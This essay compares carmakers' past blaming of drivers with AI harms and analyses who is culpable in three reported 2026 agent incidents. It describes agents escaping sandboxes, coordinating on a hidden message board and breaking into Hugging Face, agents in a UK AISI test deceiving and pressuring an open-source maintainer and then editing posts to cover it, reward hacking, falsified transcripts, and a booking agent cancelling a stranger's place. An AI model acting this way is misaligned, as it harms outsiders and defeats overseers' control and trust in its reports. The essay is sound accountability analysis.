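# Where the user-misconduct analogy fails for autonomous AI systems

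## How makers blame users, and what the comparison with AI assumes

When a product injures people, a maker who adopts the user-misconduct framing blames the user's carelessness, improper use or malice rather than the product's design. American carmakers in the years before 1966 are a well-documented example, and similar disputes have surrounded guns, gambling and social media. Critics of the artificial intelligence (AI) industry expect its companies to blame users in the same way, and some argue that they already do.

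That expectation is an argument from analogy. Judging it requires knowing why the framing worked for carmakers, what it obscured, and which features of cars and drivers an AI system would have to share for the same framing to work again.

### Carelessness, improper use and malice

"User misconduct" covers three different things. A careless user uses the product for its intended purpose but does it badly, like a driver who glances at a phone and misses a red light. A user may also mean no harm but use the product for something its maker never intended, such as towing a heavy trailer with a small car. A malicious user intends harm, like someone who drives into a crowd on purpose.

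A maker has the weakest excuse when the user was careless, because anyone who sells a mass product knows that some buyers will be tired, distracted or unskilled, and can design for them. The excuse is strongest when the user was malicious, since that user chose to cause the injury and may well find another means if the maker blocks this one. Improper use falls between the two, and a maker can claim it only after saying what the product is for. The Algorithmic Bridge, a newsletter on AI, raised this problem in an essay written in the months after OpenAI released its chatbot ChatGPT. Cars come with manuals and people learn to drive them, so a driver who runs someone over has clearly used the car wrongly. The makers of chatbots had not stated an intended purpose, so users could not depart from one.

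In everyday use, the word "misuse" tends to blur these differences, so a maker can answer a complaint about careless users with an example of a malicious one. *Whose Risks Count?* (2026), a study of 1,901 AI incidents, uses an explicit coding rule instead. An incident falls within the intended purpose if someone was using the system for what it is evidently for, even if the harm came from an error, a bias or the design. It counts as misuse only if someone departed from that purpose, and the coders then record whether this was the organisation running the system, its user or an outsider such as a fraudster. Under this rule, a user who was merely careless has not misused the system.

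### Cars and the "nut behind the wheel"

Until the 1960s, American road safety work dealt with the road and the driver rather than the vehicle, according to *A Moment in Time* (Weingroff, 2021), a history for the US Federal Highway Administration. Carmakers supported that work while they made their cars bigger, more powerful and faster. Safety advocates often called the driver "the nut behind the wheel". The industry had a commercial reason for not focusing on vehicle safety. In 1956 Ford advertised a car on its safety features, but the model did not sell, and the industry dropped safety from its sales pitches.

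Ralph Nader, a young lawyer, became interested in car safety partly through hitchhiking. In an interview with the Academy of Achievement, he remembered reaching crash scenes early and seeing steering columns rammed back through the roof, which no driver could have survived. His book *Unsafe at Any Speed* (1965) drew on this kind of observation to argue that a crash contains two collisions. First the car hits something, then the occupants hit the inside of the car. Driver error may explain why the car left the road, but not why the steering column killed the driver. The book also attacked the handling of the Chevrolet Corvair, whose rear end Nader said tended to break away and cause rollovers.

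Nader told a Senate subcommittee in February 1966 that drivers will never behave perfectly, so cars must also protect people when they make mistakes, even when they are drunk. He argued for changing the car first because it is the part society can control most and because a change to it lasts. He cited research at the federal Bureau of Public Roads that found most accidents involved "average, normally responsible drivers" working near the limit of their ability, and he asked for "remedial engineering rather than reprimand".

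William Haddon, a physician, reached a similar position from medicine. Time reported in 1966 that he had most recently directed the chronic-diseases division of New York State's health department. Akarinohon's *National Traffic and Motor Vehicle Safety Act*, an encyclopedia entry on the law, credits Haddon with seeing that epidemiology and public health methods could be used to prevent crash injuries. Epidemiologists count cases, look for the conditions they share, and change whichever condition is easiest to change, with little regard to whether the patient was at fault.

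The four big American carmakers, General Motors, Ford, Chrysler and American Motors, at first resisted, arguing that driver error and poor roads were to blame rather than their cars, according to the University of Delaware Library. General Motors also had private investigators look into Nader's life. The press found out, and the televised hearing that followed made his book a bestseller. The Senate passed the vehicle safety bill by 76 votes to 0 and the House by 317 to 0. President Lyndon Johnson signed it on 9 September 1966 and put Haddon in charge of the new safety agencies. Federal standards would bind carmakers for the first time, starting with the 1968 models. A companion act paid for state programmes on roads and drivers, so Congress still saw drivers as part of the problem, but it no longer treated their faults as a reason to look no further.

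The Nation, citing a safety group's figures, put the American traffic death rate at 5.50 per hundred million vehicle miles in 1966 and 1.07 in 2014, a fall of about 80%. Roads, emergency medicine and drink-driving laws also changed over those decades, so vehicle standards can't account for all of it. But the fall is far too large for anyone to maintain that deaths on that scale were simply an unavoidable result of bad driving.

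### The 94% figure

People continued to attribute crashes to drivers after 1966, and the best-known figure supporting this view came from the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the successor to Haddon's agencies. NHTSA's fact sheet *Critical Reasons for Crashes Investigated in the National Motor Vehicle Crash Causation Survey* (2015) attributed the "critical reason" for a crash to the driver in 94% of cases (±2.2 percentage points), to the vehicle in about 2%, and to roads and weather in about another 2%. The remainder was unknown.

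The number comes from a careful survey. NHTSA's *National Motor Vehicle Crash Causation Survey* (2008), a report to Congress, describes how researchers monitored police and ambulance radio and drove to crashes before they were cleared. A crash qualified if it happened between 6 a.m. and midnight, dispatchers had sent an ambulance, the police were still there, and at least one of the first three vehicles was a light passenger vehicle too damaged to drive away. The researchers sampled by area, time of day, day of the week and finally individual crash, and statisticians weighted each crash by the inverse of its chance of selection. Between July 2005 and December 2007, they collected 5,470 usable crashes (5,471 in the report to Congress), representing about 2.19 million nationwide. The researchers interviewed drivers and witnesses at the scene and had about 600 items to record.

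The researchers treated every crash as a "simplified linear chain" of events. They normally assigned each crash only one "critical reason", the immediate reason for the event that made the crash imminent, which was often the last failure in the chain. Because a driver is at the controls until the end, the last failure will usually be the driver's.

In one case from the report, a pickup truck with almost no tread on its rear tyres was overtaking a minivan in the rain when the driver felt the rear end slip. The truck spun, struck a concrete barrier and then hit the minivan. NHTSA presented the case as an example of vehicle deficiency, but the coding lists the tyres only as an associated factor and gives the critical reason as a driver's decision error, "too fast for conditions". The researchers did not always assign the reason to the driver. When a woman drove past a stop sign completely covered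 by leaves and branches, they assigned it to the road.

NHTSA itself warned that the critical reason is "not intended to be interpreted as the cause of the crash" or as an assignment of fault. It added that the researchers had only looked at the vehicles from outside, so the 2% figure for vehicles might not include internal faults. Congress had authorised the survey to guide crash-avoidance technology such as stability control and lane-departure warnings, so the agency recorded driver errors to show engineers what to work on, not to blame drivers.

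Most of this was lost as people repeated the number. Popular Science quotes Elaine Chao, then US transportation secretary, as writing that "the major factor in 94 percent of all fatal crashes is human error". The figure referred to the last failure before a crash, in crashes that needed a tow truck, but Chao presented it as the major factor in fatal crashes. In Maine, a resident who wanted the legislature to pass a bill on vehicle inspections attached NHTSA's fact sheet to a statement that drivers cause 94% of accidents and mechanical failure only 2%, and that no data supported inspections. But the researchers behind those figures had barely inspected the vehicles.

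In January 2022, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) stated on its website, in a passage on the promise of self-driving cars, that human error was behind 94% of serious crashes. Jennifer Homendy, who chaired the National Transportation Safety Board, the federal body that investigates transport accidents, told the Associated Press that month that the figure was misleading and that the government should stop using it. She said it "relieves everybody else of responsibility", according to the report carried by Sentinel Colorado. Safety groups had raised similar objections in a letter to the transportation secretary a month earlier, and NHTSA promised to change the wording. The critics judged that the number held back reform, but nobody in the dispute measured whether it did. The reasoning is flawed in any case, because even if drivers did cause 94% of serious crashes, altering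 cars might save more lives than correcting drivers.

### Who is who in an AI system

AI involves more parties than a maker and a user. The developer is the organisation that trains an AI model, the deployer builds the model into a service or puts it to work, and the user is the person who gives the system its task. One company can be both developer and deployer. An AI agent is an AI system that pursues a goal over many steps, choosing and taking actions without approval for each one.

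Suppose a travel company builds a booking agent on a developer's model, and a customer asks it for the cheapest flight to Lisbon. The agent searches, compares fares, fills in forms and pays. If the customer told it to pay with a stolen card, the harm is misuse, in which a person uses an AI system for a harmful or forbidden end. If the customer asked only for a cheap ticket, and the agent got one by falsely claiming a bereavement discount, the problem is misalignment, in which an AI system pursues ends or uses means that its developer and user did not intend. A customer who types in the wrong date has been careless but has not misused the agent.

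### When an old case supports a prediction

An argument from analogy notes that two things are alike in certain known respects and that one of them has some further feature, then concludes that the other plausibly has it too. This form of argument is far too permissive, since any two things are alike in countless ways. Philosophers have therefore tried to identify which similarities matter, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Analogy and Analogical Reasoning* (2013) surveys their answers.

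In 1966, Mary Hesse set two conditions for analogies in science that also bear on the comparison between cars and AI. The known similarities must be causally connected to the feature one wants to predict, and the new case must not turn out to lack anything essential to that connection. For example, physicists had modelled heat conduction on fluid flow until they learned that heat is not conserved. Conservation was central to the theory of fluids, so on Hesse's account the analogy became unacceptable.

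One can object that "essential" is too strict if it means essential in general. From the fact that a square encloses the most area of any rectangle with a given perimeter, one can reasonably guess that a cube encloses the most volume of any box with a given surface area, even though a box's third dimension seems an essential difference. Paul Bartha's 2010 account meets this objection by starting from the argument itself. One first spells out what connects the known features to the result in the old case, then asks whether the features that connection depends on are present in the new case and whether any critical difference breaks it, ignoring all other differences.

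In 1932 the House of Lords held a manufacturer liable to a consumer who fell ill from ginger beer with a dead snail in the bottle, partly because the consumer had no chance to examine the contents. English judges later extended the principle to an engineering firm whose careless repair made a lift collapse, although lifts and ginger beer have little else in common. They refused to apply it when a defective crane injured a workman, because he could examine the crane and knew of the defects. The outcome in these cases depended on what the injured person was able to check.

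Some analogies make a conclusion probable, while others show only that it deserves to be taken seriously. The weaker kind is enough for a critic who wants regulators to watch for blame-shifting by AI companies. But someone who would leave AI safety to the courts, trusting them to eventually hold developers responsible as they did carmakers, needs an analogy that makes that outcome probable.

### The comparison as an argument

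Critics seldom write the comparison out in full. Stated as premises, each of which held well enough for cars and must also hold for AI, it runs as follows:

1. A human user's act stands between the product and the harm.
2. Observers can tell the product and the user apart.
3. Most harm comes from ordinary use, not from determined malice.
4. Injuries recur, and people can count them.

The conclusion is a prediction that AI developers will blame users, that this will hide design remedies, and that evidence and liability will eventually shift the blame towards developers. Design remedies are changes to the product that reduce harm however the user behaves.

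Each premise mattered in the history of cars. Carmakers could blame drivers for crashes because drivers were steering. They could not have done so without a human act between the car and the crash, so the prediction that makers will blame users depends heavily on this premise.

General Motors and Nader both needed to distinguish the car from the driver, General Motors to blame the driver and Nader to blame the Corvair. An engineer can measure a steering column or the tread on a tyre regardless of who was driving, and can fit a different one without changing the driver. When the product and its user are hard to separate, an investigator has trouble saying what a change to the product alone would have done.

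The claim that the framing hid useful remedies depends mostly on the third premise. The Bureau of Public Roads had found that the drivers in its accidents were mainly ordinary people, and the driver errors in the later NHTSA survey look ordinary too. Inattention and other recognition failures made up 41%, decision errors such as speeding or misjudging a gap 33%, performance errors such as overcorrecting 11%, and failures to perform at all, most commonly because the driver was asleep, 7%. The fact sheet has no category for deliberate harm. A better car helps these drivers because they aren't trying to defeat its design. A collapsible steering column does not protect a pedestrian from a driver who means to run them down.

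Crash statistics allowed blame to shift away from drivers, because a single crash can always be put down to the driver's bad luck or bad judgement. In 1959 Nader could already cite five million reported accidents and nearly 40,000 deaths a year. With such figures, researchers can compare car models, or the years before and after a standard was introduced. Haddon's epidemiology depended on them.

The car story supports the point about liability less well than the one about evidence. People sued over the Corvair's design, and General Motors cited the lawsuits as its reason for investigating Nader, but it was Congress that shifted responsibility to carmakers in 1966. For support on liability, critics can look to other industries. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) names aviation, pharmaceuticals and nuclear power as fields where liability, oversight and professional standards have made safety failures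 extremely expensive for companies.

### Why critics find it persuasive

AI companies seem to have incentives similar to those of makers in other industries. *The AI Risk Spectrum* distinguishes corporate indifference, in which a company knowingly accepts a risk to protect its revenue or market position, from both accidents and misuse. Its example is tobacco companies, which learned from their own research that cigarettes caused cancer and kept selling them for decades. The same pattern can occur in any industry where a company keeps the gains while other people bear the harm, and such a company has a strong reason to talk about its customers' choices.

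Critics also think AI companies already use the language that earlier makers used to blame users. In *How Shifting Responsibility for AI Harms Undermines Democratic Accountability*, Maitra, Lang and Hernández Jurado (2025) cite OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, who told a US Senate hearing that the company wanted to trust adult users "to be responsible with the tool". In their view, the notice under ChatGPT's answers, which tells people to check important information, shifts work from the company to its customers. They say the same of the companion apps Character.AI and Replika, which reminded users that the AI was not a real person or was not equipped to give advice. A disclaimer does not in itself accuse users of anything, and they accept that some users do bear responsibility, such as lawyers who cite invented cases in court. They object to apps that mislead people badly enough to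 need the warning but that teenagers can still use freely.

Some research points the same way, though it doesn't measure how common the behaviour is. In *Push and Pushback in Contesting AI*, Pi, Lichner and colleagues (2026) examined 43 disputes in which affected people, unions, campaigners or regulators made demands of those who build or run AI systems. They found six kinds of response, including denying responsibility, playing down the harm and avoiding scrutiny. They chose well-documented, high-impact cases for depth and variety, so the disputes are not a representative sample of how AI companies behave. *Intimacy as Service, Harm as Externality* (2026) draws on interviews with users of AI companions and concludes that platforms profit from emotional engagement while "deflecting responsibility back onto the users who experience it". This conclusion reflects the users' accounts, and the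 companies would no doubt describe the matter differently.

Lazzaro (2025), in *Two misuses of popular AI tools spark the question*, compared the reply that AI is only a tool with the long American arguments over guns and social media. The article followed a case in which a man blew up a Tesla Cybertruck outside a Las Vegas hotel. According to the police, he had asked ChatGPT about explosives and ammunition. The information was available elsewhere, and OpenAI said the chatbot had warned against harmful or illegal activities. Lazzaro argued that ease of use is a matter of design, since a tool that removes the need for skill also removes an obstacle. The Algorithmic Bridge discussed a similar, earlier dispute in which the investor Mike Solana mocked the idea that Microsoft's Bing chatbot was dangerous because an expert had deliberately broken its filters to produce misinformation. The newsletter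 sided with the chatbot's critics but conceded that Solana was partly right. It also argued that companies that could not say how their systems would fail should not expect users to work it out.

*Unsafe at any AUC* (Kroll, Smart and colleagues, 2026) comes closest to a scholarly restatement of Nader, and its title replaces his "speed" with a common measure of model performance. Kroll, Smart and colleagues object to treating AI as so new that safety has to start from scratch. They argue that disasters such as the Challenger explosion happened because people inside the organisations knew about hazards and did not act on them, and that AI companies show the same rushed schedules, weak controls and faith in technical fixes. They fault much current AI safety work for passing responsibility down to front-line developers or users. They also decline to treat risk "from AI" as a disaster in itself,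 particularly where talk of it draws attention away from the people and organisations around the system.

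## Harm done by AI agents when no user is at fault

The first premise of the comparison with cars is that the product causes harm through a user's act. That premise looks doubtful for AI agents, because a person can give an agent a harmless task and find out afterwards that it injured a stranger while carrying it out. Three incidents that came to light in July and August 2026 fit that description, some better than others.

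### Four conditions for blame

A person is culpable for a harm when four conditions hold. They contributed to it by acting or failing to act, they had enough control to avoid it, and they knew or should have known of the risk. They also breached a duty by taking less care than someone in their position owed to the people at risk.

A person is at fault for a harm if they contributed to it, could have avoided it, knew or should have known the risk, and breached a duty. A driver who causes a crash by running a red light while reading a text message meets all four conditions. If the brakes fail without warning, the driver has contributed to the crash but could not have avoided it. A surgeon whose patient dies in a properly performed operation contributed to the death, controlled the knife and knew the risk, but breached no duty. People disagree most often about knowledge, because what someone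 should have known depends on their expertise and the warnings they had received. In a large organisation, one team may also have information that another team needs but lacks.

### OpenAI's agents break into Hugging Face

In July 2026 OpenAI was measuring how well two of its models could attack software. The test, ExploitGym, has 898 tasks. Each gives the agent a weakness in a program to exploit and requires it to retrieve a piece of data as proof. The agents worked in sandboxes, closed environments that should have kept them off the internet and apart from one another. To find the upper limit of the models' abilities, OpenAI had switched off the filters that normally block dangerous cyber work.

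OpenAI described the events in a technical report that August. During training in the spring, agents that could not complete their tasks started leaving notes for one another in an internal service that supplied them with software. By the end of May, some had used a flaw in the service to reach the internet, and an OpenAI team had seen both the notes and the forbidden access. On 27 June, a monitoring tool raised an alarm. The staff on call traced it to an ExploitGym run, saw that agents were using the service as a message board, and advised that nobody needed to stop the run. A week later, the agents' traffic crashed the service, and OpenAI found that the agents had taken administrator control of it. The company rebuilt the service, closed the flaws it knew of, and restarted the tests on 7 July.

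The next day agents reached the internet again, through a previously unknown flaw. On 10 July one agent found login credentials that users of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets, had left publicly exposed. The agent posted them on a new message board. From 11 to 13 July agents used these credentials, along with weaknesses in Hugging Face's own systems, to run commands on its servers, read internal data and copy four private code repositories. Hugging Face announced the break-in on 16 July. OpenAI contacted the company the following day as a worried customer, and did not work out until 20 July that the intruders were probably its own agents.

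OpenAI allowed an outside investigation by two people from METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, and one from the safety group Redwood Research. They published on the same day as OpenAI, according to Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026). METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) reports that about 1,200 agents shared more than 70,000 messages and files on the message board, and that about 700 agents took part in the attack. Roughly 95% of the agents ran on an internal OpenAI research model, and the rest ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI sells.

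No one outside OpenAI had asked for the intrusion. *Washington Can't Afford to Ignore AI's Warning Shot* (2026), a commentary from the American security think tank CNAS, states that no human directed it, and both investigations trace it to routine ExploitGym tasks. OpenAI had trained the models, built the test environment and set the tasks, so it was the developer, deployer and user.

Many of the tasks had no solution because the weakness they named could not be used to break in. In OpenAI's runs, no model solved 198 of the 898 tasks (22%), but those 198 made up 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board. METR cites an estimate by the benchmark's developers that 30% to 40% of the targets are impossible by the intended route. That estimate may be higher than OpenAI's 22% because agents can sometimes reach the right answer another way. Agents that had longer to work were also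 more likely to join the board.

OpenAI had partly trained the agents to respond to obstacles this way. Reinforcement learning strengthens whatever behaviour earns a good score across many tasks, and when OpenAI reviewed its training records, it found that cheating had sometimes earned one. One agent had to recreate a program that it could test but not see, so it got into the place where the original was stored and copied it. Another had to publish a post showing a particular time on a site with no way to set the time, so it took full control of its machine and altered the record. Such out-of-bounds probing became more common over one of the training runs that produced the research model.

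Whoever wrote the prompts bears little of the blame. The prompts told each agent to use only the named weakness and warned that any other approach would fail. The agents acknowledged in their written reasoning that the attack was outside their task. *The OpenAI models that hacked Hugging Face*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, argues that the models broke the letter and spirit of their instructions to get a higher apparent score.

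Within hours of setting up the board, the agents had worked out how to generate the correct answers. But they had read the published description of ExploitGym and took it to mean that the scorer would also check how they got those answers. OpenAI's version ran no such check, so the agents did not need to enter Hugging Face. METR concludes that they entered mainly to learn how the scorer worked, while OpenAI says they were looking for ready-made solutions. No human had given them either goal.

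OpenAI is harder to excuse. It contributed at every stage, and it could have stopped the runs, as it did soon after it traced the alarm of 19 July to them. Its best defence is that the incident was hard to foresee. OpenAI calls it an outlier that took "a rare and unexpected confluence of events", and nobody had known about the flaw that let the agents out on 8 July. This defence has some merit, since only a small fraction of the tens of thousands of agents in the tests found the board. But more than nine in ten of the 533 agents that had been active on the board for some hours before the attack joined in, so the behaviour was normal for agents in that situation.

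Someone who should have foreseen a kind of harm can be at fault even if they couldn't have foreseen exactly how it would happen. If a dog has twice dug its way out of a garden, its owner isn't excused because it jumped the fence the third time. By 7 July, agents had reached the internet without permission and taken over an internal service, and OpenAI's responders had seen much of this, but nobody at the company had put the facts together. In early July, the leaders in charge of incident response did not know that the message board existed or understand why it mattered, although on-call staff had found one on 27 June. Perhaps no single employee met the knowledge condition, but the company as a whole did. OpenAI concedes that some early signals "could have triggered an earlier response", and says that the monitoring it has since installed, which scans the models' written reasoning, would have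 alerted its security team more than a day before the break-in.

Most of the evidence about training and missed alarms comes from OpenAI, because the outside investigators did not cover either. These admissions are against the company's interest, so they are easier to believe than its reassurances. The transcripts were so long that the investigators left much of the reading to AI agents running on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models under investigation. They also found that about 7% of the transcripts contained falsified records of what an agent had done. The falsifications they found were small trials, aimed at the automated scorer and not at people. Even so, investigators of AI agents have to allow for the possibility that an agent altered the evidence, which crash investigators don't have to do with a car.

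The LessWrong essay argues that the incident is much stronger evidence of failures in containment and monitoring than of poor alignment methods, because OpenAI has not disclosed what alignment training the models received. This conclusion also fits the culpability test, since nobody can yet say whether better training was possible for OpenAI in July, but the company could certainly have halted the tests.

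### A government tester and a missing prohibition

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) is a government body that tests advanced AI models. On 28 July 2026 its security staff noticed unusual traffic leaving a test in which agents had to find a protected piece of data on a simulated network. AISI's *Incident Report* covers 122 runs of the test with seven models. In 10 of those runs, agents took a total of 19 unsanctioned actions against real people or organisations on the live internet. In the worst sequence, an agent tried to slip malicious code into an open-source project and invented several people to pressure a maintainer into accepting it. When someone challenged the code, the agent edited its earlier posts to make them look harmless. A human reviewer rejected the code, and AISI found no resulting harm.

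Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) attributes 17 of the 19 acts to the company's own model, Claude Mythos 5, in nine of that model's 43 runs. The other two acts came from one of GPT-5.6 Sol's 35 runs, and there were none in the 44 runs of five other models. A gap this wide under similar conditions suggests that the model mattered as well as the test. However, the numbers are small, and the runs were not independent, because one agent left accounts and instructions on a public site that later agents found and used.

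AISI attributes the behaviour only partly to the model. It had deliberately left internet access open so that agents could download tools, and had switched off the developers' cyber filters. In some runs, an error in the prompt led the agent to conclude wrongly that it had to exceed the intended limits to finish the task. In other runs, the agent had all the instructions it needed and targeted outsiders anyway. Nobody had told the agents to leave real people alone or not to deceive them. AISI explains that such instructions had not clearly seemed necessary for models with alignment training, which is meant to make a model act as its developer intends.

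In a follow-up published in October, AISI (2026) replayed the scenario in simulation and told Mythos 5 that its target was a real person with no part in the test. This did not lower the rate of attack. *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026) gives the technical detail. The model often wrote, for unsound reasons, that the people it was targeting were simulated. It also frequently attacked in situations where, when the researchers asked it directly, it said an attack would harm real people. The researchers found similar results in models from other companies. Newer Claude models attacked less often, but they also wrote more often that they were in a test, so it is hard to know how they would act outside one.

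The case for holding AISI, an expert tester, at fault for leaving out a prohibition rests on what it knew. On 21 July, AISI reported cheating in all its cyber capability evaluations, and OpenAI publicly disclosed that its agents had broken into Hugging Face during a test of the same general kind. The unsanctioned acts in AISI's test began on 25 July. Because AISI exists to anticipate what models might do, it could have recognised that its own test carried a similar risk, although it had only four days to revise its testing programme.

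In the tester's defence, people don't normally have to forbid fraud. A firm that hires a locksmith to test its doors doesn't tell him not to threaten the neighbours, and if he does threaten them, nobody blames the wording of the contract. But this defence depends on how much reason the tester had to trust an agent as it would trust a locksmith, and by late July the grounds for that trust were weak.

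It is also doubtful that a prohibition would have worked. AISI's replays gave the model information about the target but no order to leave it alone. But the ExploitGym agents had an explicit limit and spent days trying to get round it. If a prohibition would have changed little, leaving it out contributed little to the harm.

AISI is more to blame for allowing open internet access and for not building monitoring to watch the test as it ran. It controlled both, and tighter arrangements would have limited the damage whatever the model did. Nader preferred engineering to reprimand for the same reason. AISI largely agrees. It accepts that it did not revisit its judgement on internet access "quickly enough as capabilities advanced", and that good containment should not depend on a model choosing to stay within bounds.

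Anthropic contributed by training the model, and the follow-up leaves little doubt that the model's alignment was part of the problem. It is less clear whether the company breached a duty. Developers give models to AISI so that this kind of behaviour is found before it reaches the public, so it would be odd to treat the handover itself as a wrong.

In other tests that went wrong, more of the fault lay with the people who set them up. Anthropic has described four incidents in cybersecurity evaluations built by one outside partner. The testers had told Claude that it was in a simulation with no internet access, but a configuration error had connected it to the open internet. Claude then reviewed 9.2 million flagged transcripts for Anthropic and found no other case of similar or greater severity. Acting on a false assurance from operators is weaker evidence of misalignment than attacking after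 being told that the target is real.

### The gym booking

In Australia, Andrew Bird asked his AI assistant to book him into a popular morning gym class. Men's Fitness' *AI assistant hacked Australian gym* identifies him as head of AI at Affinda, a technology company. The assistant ran on OpenClaw, an open-source system for AI agents, connected to Anthropic's Claude. It found a weakness in the gym's booking system and reserved classes further ahead than allowed, by weeks according to AUSCERT's *Week in review* (2026) and by months according to Axios' *Tenacious AI agents expose dark side of machine autonomy* (2026).

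Bird then asked the agent to move him up a waiting list. The booking system had no check to stop one customer from cancelling another's place, and the agent removed a stranger from the list. When Bird asked the agent to put the person back, it replied that it couldn't, according to Information Age's *AI agent hacks gym to book workout*.

These accounts appear to come from a single report by the Australian broadcaster ABC, which drew on Bird's own exchanges with the agent. Bird's employer also sells AI products. The details are therefore best treated as allegations, though the Australian Signals Directorate, the government's cyber agency, took them seriously enough to issue advice.

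Bird's request was ordinary, but he had been experimenting with the agent and had more reason than most people to know that such systems find loopholes. When he asked for a class, he had no particular reason to expect a break-in, but by the time he asked about the waiting list, the agent had already made bookings that the gym's rules did not allow, and he could move up the list only if someone else moved down. Still, he did not ask the agent to remove anyone, and he tried to reverse the removal once he knew about it. He was careless at most, and a gym member without his background would hardly have been careless at all.

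OECD's *Claude AI Agent Hacks Melbourne Gym Booking System, Cancels User's Reservation* (2026), an entry in an automated incident monitor, describes the AI system as "used and misused" to exploit a flaw in the booking system. An AI wrote that description, and the OECD does not present it as an official view. Under the coding rule in *Whose Risks Count?*, "misused" is the wrong label, because booking a class is what a booking assistant is for.

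ASD (2026) classed the incident as goal misalignment, in which an agent takes a shortcut that achieves what the user asked for but conflicts with what the user meant. It nevertheless first advises users to keep agents to low-risk tasks, limit their access, and review and approve what they do. It then advises online services and software makers to secure their systems, but it gives no advice on how developers should train agents. The guidance is sensible for someone who owns an agent today, but it has the same gap as American road safety work before 1966.

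The maker of the booking software is more to blame than Bird. The software didn't check that customers were cancelling only their own bookings. That check is a basic precaution, and omitting it would have mattered just as much if a spiteful human had found the gap.

### Do tests with the safeguards off count?

The Hugging Face and AISI incidents both happened in tests with the developers' filters off, and a company may fairly object that such tests reveal little about the products it sells. OpenAI has some figures to support this. After the incident, it built an evaluation of how readily a model attacks systems outside its task while working on ExploitGym. In preliminary experiments, OpenAI found that replacing the sparse instructions of a research test with the instructions and surrounding software of its commercial products could cut the behaviour more than a hundredfold. OpenAI also recommends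 that customers use a second model to check risky actions before an agent carries them out. This check would have flagged most of the dangerous steps in each run OpenAI examined. OpenAI never intended to release the research model that drove the attack, and AISI reports no clear indication of similar behaviour outside tests.

A hundredfold cut deserves some weight, even though it is a best case from early experiments by the company with the most to gain from it. In AISI's test, Mythos 5 took unsanctioned action in about 21% of its runs. Nobody has shown that the same cut would apply there, but if it did, roughly one run in 480 would still have involved unsanctioned action. Even a rate that low could mean many such actions, because Axios expects that billions of agents could soon be acting on people's behalf.

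The objection also depends on a clearer distinction between test systems and products than exists. OpenAI sells GPT-5.6 Sol, though with filters that the test version lacked. iTnews' *Anthropic's Mythos 5 targeted real developers in UK cyber test* reports that Anthropic offers Mythos 5 to invited partners without the safety classifiers of its publicly available counterpart. The gym agent ran on a commercial model and was used in someone's daily life.

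The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations* reports that METR had documented 44 incidents of agents from major developers acting against their users' intentions, breaking out of test environments or faking results. That total combines different kinds of failure, gives no rate, and is probably incomplete because such incidents can take months to surface. In September, Australia's prime minister, Anthony Albanese, told reporters that an OpenAI agent had infiltrated a public health website earlier in the northern summer, according to the American network ABC News' *'Extreme concern': OpenAI agent hacked Australian public health website, prime minister says* (2026).

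The objection is a good reason not to read the test results as failure rates for products on sale, but it is a much weaker defence against blame. Hugging Face and the open-source maintainers were real outside parties, and no customer contributed to what happened to them. If the usual safeguards would have prevented an intrusion, the people who switched them off had control over it and owed outsiders some other protection. OpenAI relied on its sandbox for that protection even after agents had escaped from it.

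### Who meets the conditions

The table applies the four conditions to the main parties. Its entries are judgements on the evidence so far, and no court has made them.

| Incident | Party | Contributed | Could have avoided it | Knew or should have known | Breached a duty |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hugging Face | OpenAI, as developer and user | Yes | Yes | Yes, by early July | Probably |
| Hugging Face | Maker of the internal software service | Yes, through flaws | Partly | Not of the new flaws | No sign of it |
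| AISI test | AISI, as user | Yes | Yes | In part | Arguably, on internet access and monitoring |
| AISI test | Anthropic, as developer | Yes | Partly | Unclear | Unclear |
| Gym booking | The user | Yes | Partly | Little at first, more later | Slightly, if at all |
| Gym booking | Anthropic, as developer | Yes | Partly | Yes, of the general tendency | Open to dispute |
| Gym booking | Maker of the booking software | Yes | Yes | Yes | Probably |

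In every row, a human act comes before the harm because someone set the task, but the agent makes a long series of choices in between. NHTSA focused on the last failure before a crash, which tended to be the driver's but under the same rule would here be the agent's. A company that wanted to blame its users would have to argue that they were careless in wording the task, granting access or monitoring the agent, and user carelessness is the weakest excuse a maker has.

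When no user is at fault, other people may still be. People chose the rewards in OpenAI's training, restarted its tests on 7 July and left AISI's internet connection open. But the gym booking gives some reason to doubt that someone is always culpable, since any fault there is small and spread over several parties.

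## Who answers for the harm when no user is at fault

Philosophers call a harm a responsibility gap when blame seems due but no human meets the conditions for it. The gym booking comes close to one. If AI agents produce many such gaps, a developer facing a complaint can argue that nobody was to blame, instead of having to blame a careless user.

### The argument for a gap

Andreas Matthias gave the problem its name in *The Responsibility Gap* (2004). He was writing about machines that learn while they work, such as a lift controller that adapts to the traffic in its building. His reasoning has four steps:

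1. People are responsible for what a machine does only if they know enough about how it will behave and can control it.
2. A learning machine follows rules that it has formed from experience, which its makers did not write and cannot fully predict.
3. Its makers and operators therefore lack the knowledge and control that responsibility requires.
4. Nobody else has them either, so when the machine does harm, no one can fairly take the blame.

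Matthias did not expect society to give up such machines, so he thought it would have to deal with the responsibility gap. Robert Sparrow instead argued in *Killer Robots* (2007) that armies should not use autonomous weapons, because a just war requires that someone answer for the deaths. He imagined an autonomous aircraft that deliberately bombs soldiers who have signalled their surrender. If the programmers disclosed the system's limits, it seems unfair to blame them for choices they neither predicted nor encouraged. The commanding officer sent the aircraft out but did not pick that target, and punishing the aircraft would be pointless because it cannot suffer.

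The third step of Sparrow's argument is the weakest. Someone who cannot predict what a machine will do may still know that it is risky, and its unpredictability is one reason to think so. OpenAI's staff could not have predicted the route to Hugging Face, but they had already seen agents get out. Sparrow also considered only programmers, officers and machines, and left out the organisation that employs the people. OpenAI's case suggests that a company can be at fault even when no single employee is.

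Today's agents also differ from the machines Matthias described. Most run on a model that doesn't change after training, so the developer can test the same model it will release, although a long task may still lead the agent into situations that no test covered. A narrower responsibility gap remains when everyone took reasonable care given what they knew, but the agent still did something that would be a serious wrong if a person did it.

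### Blame, answers and compensation

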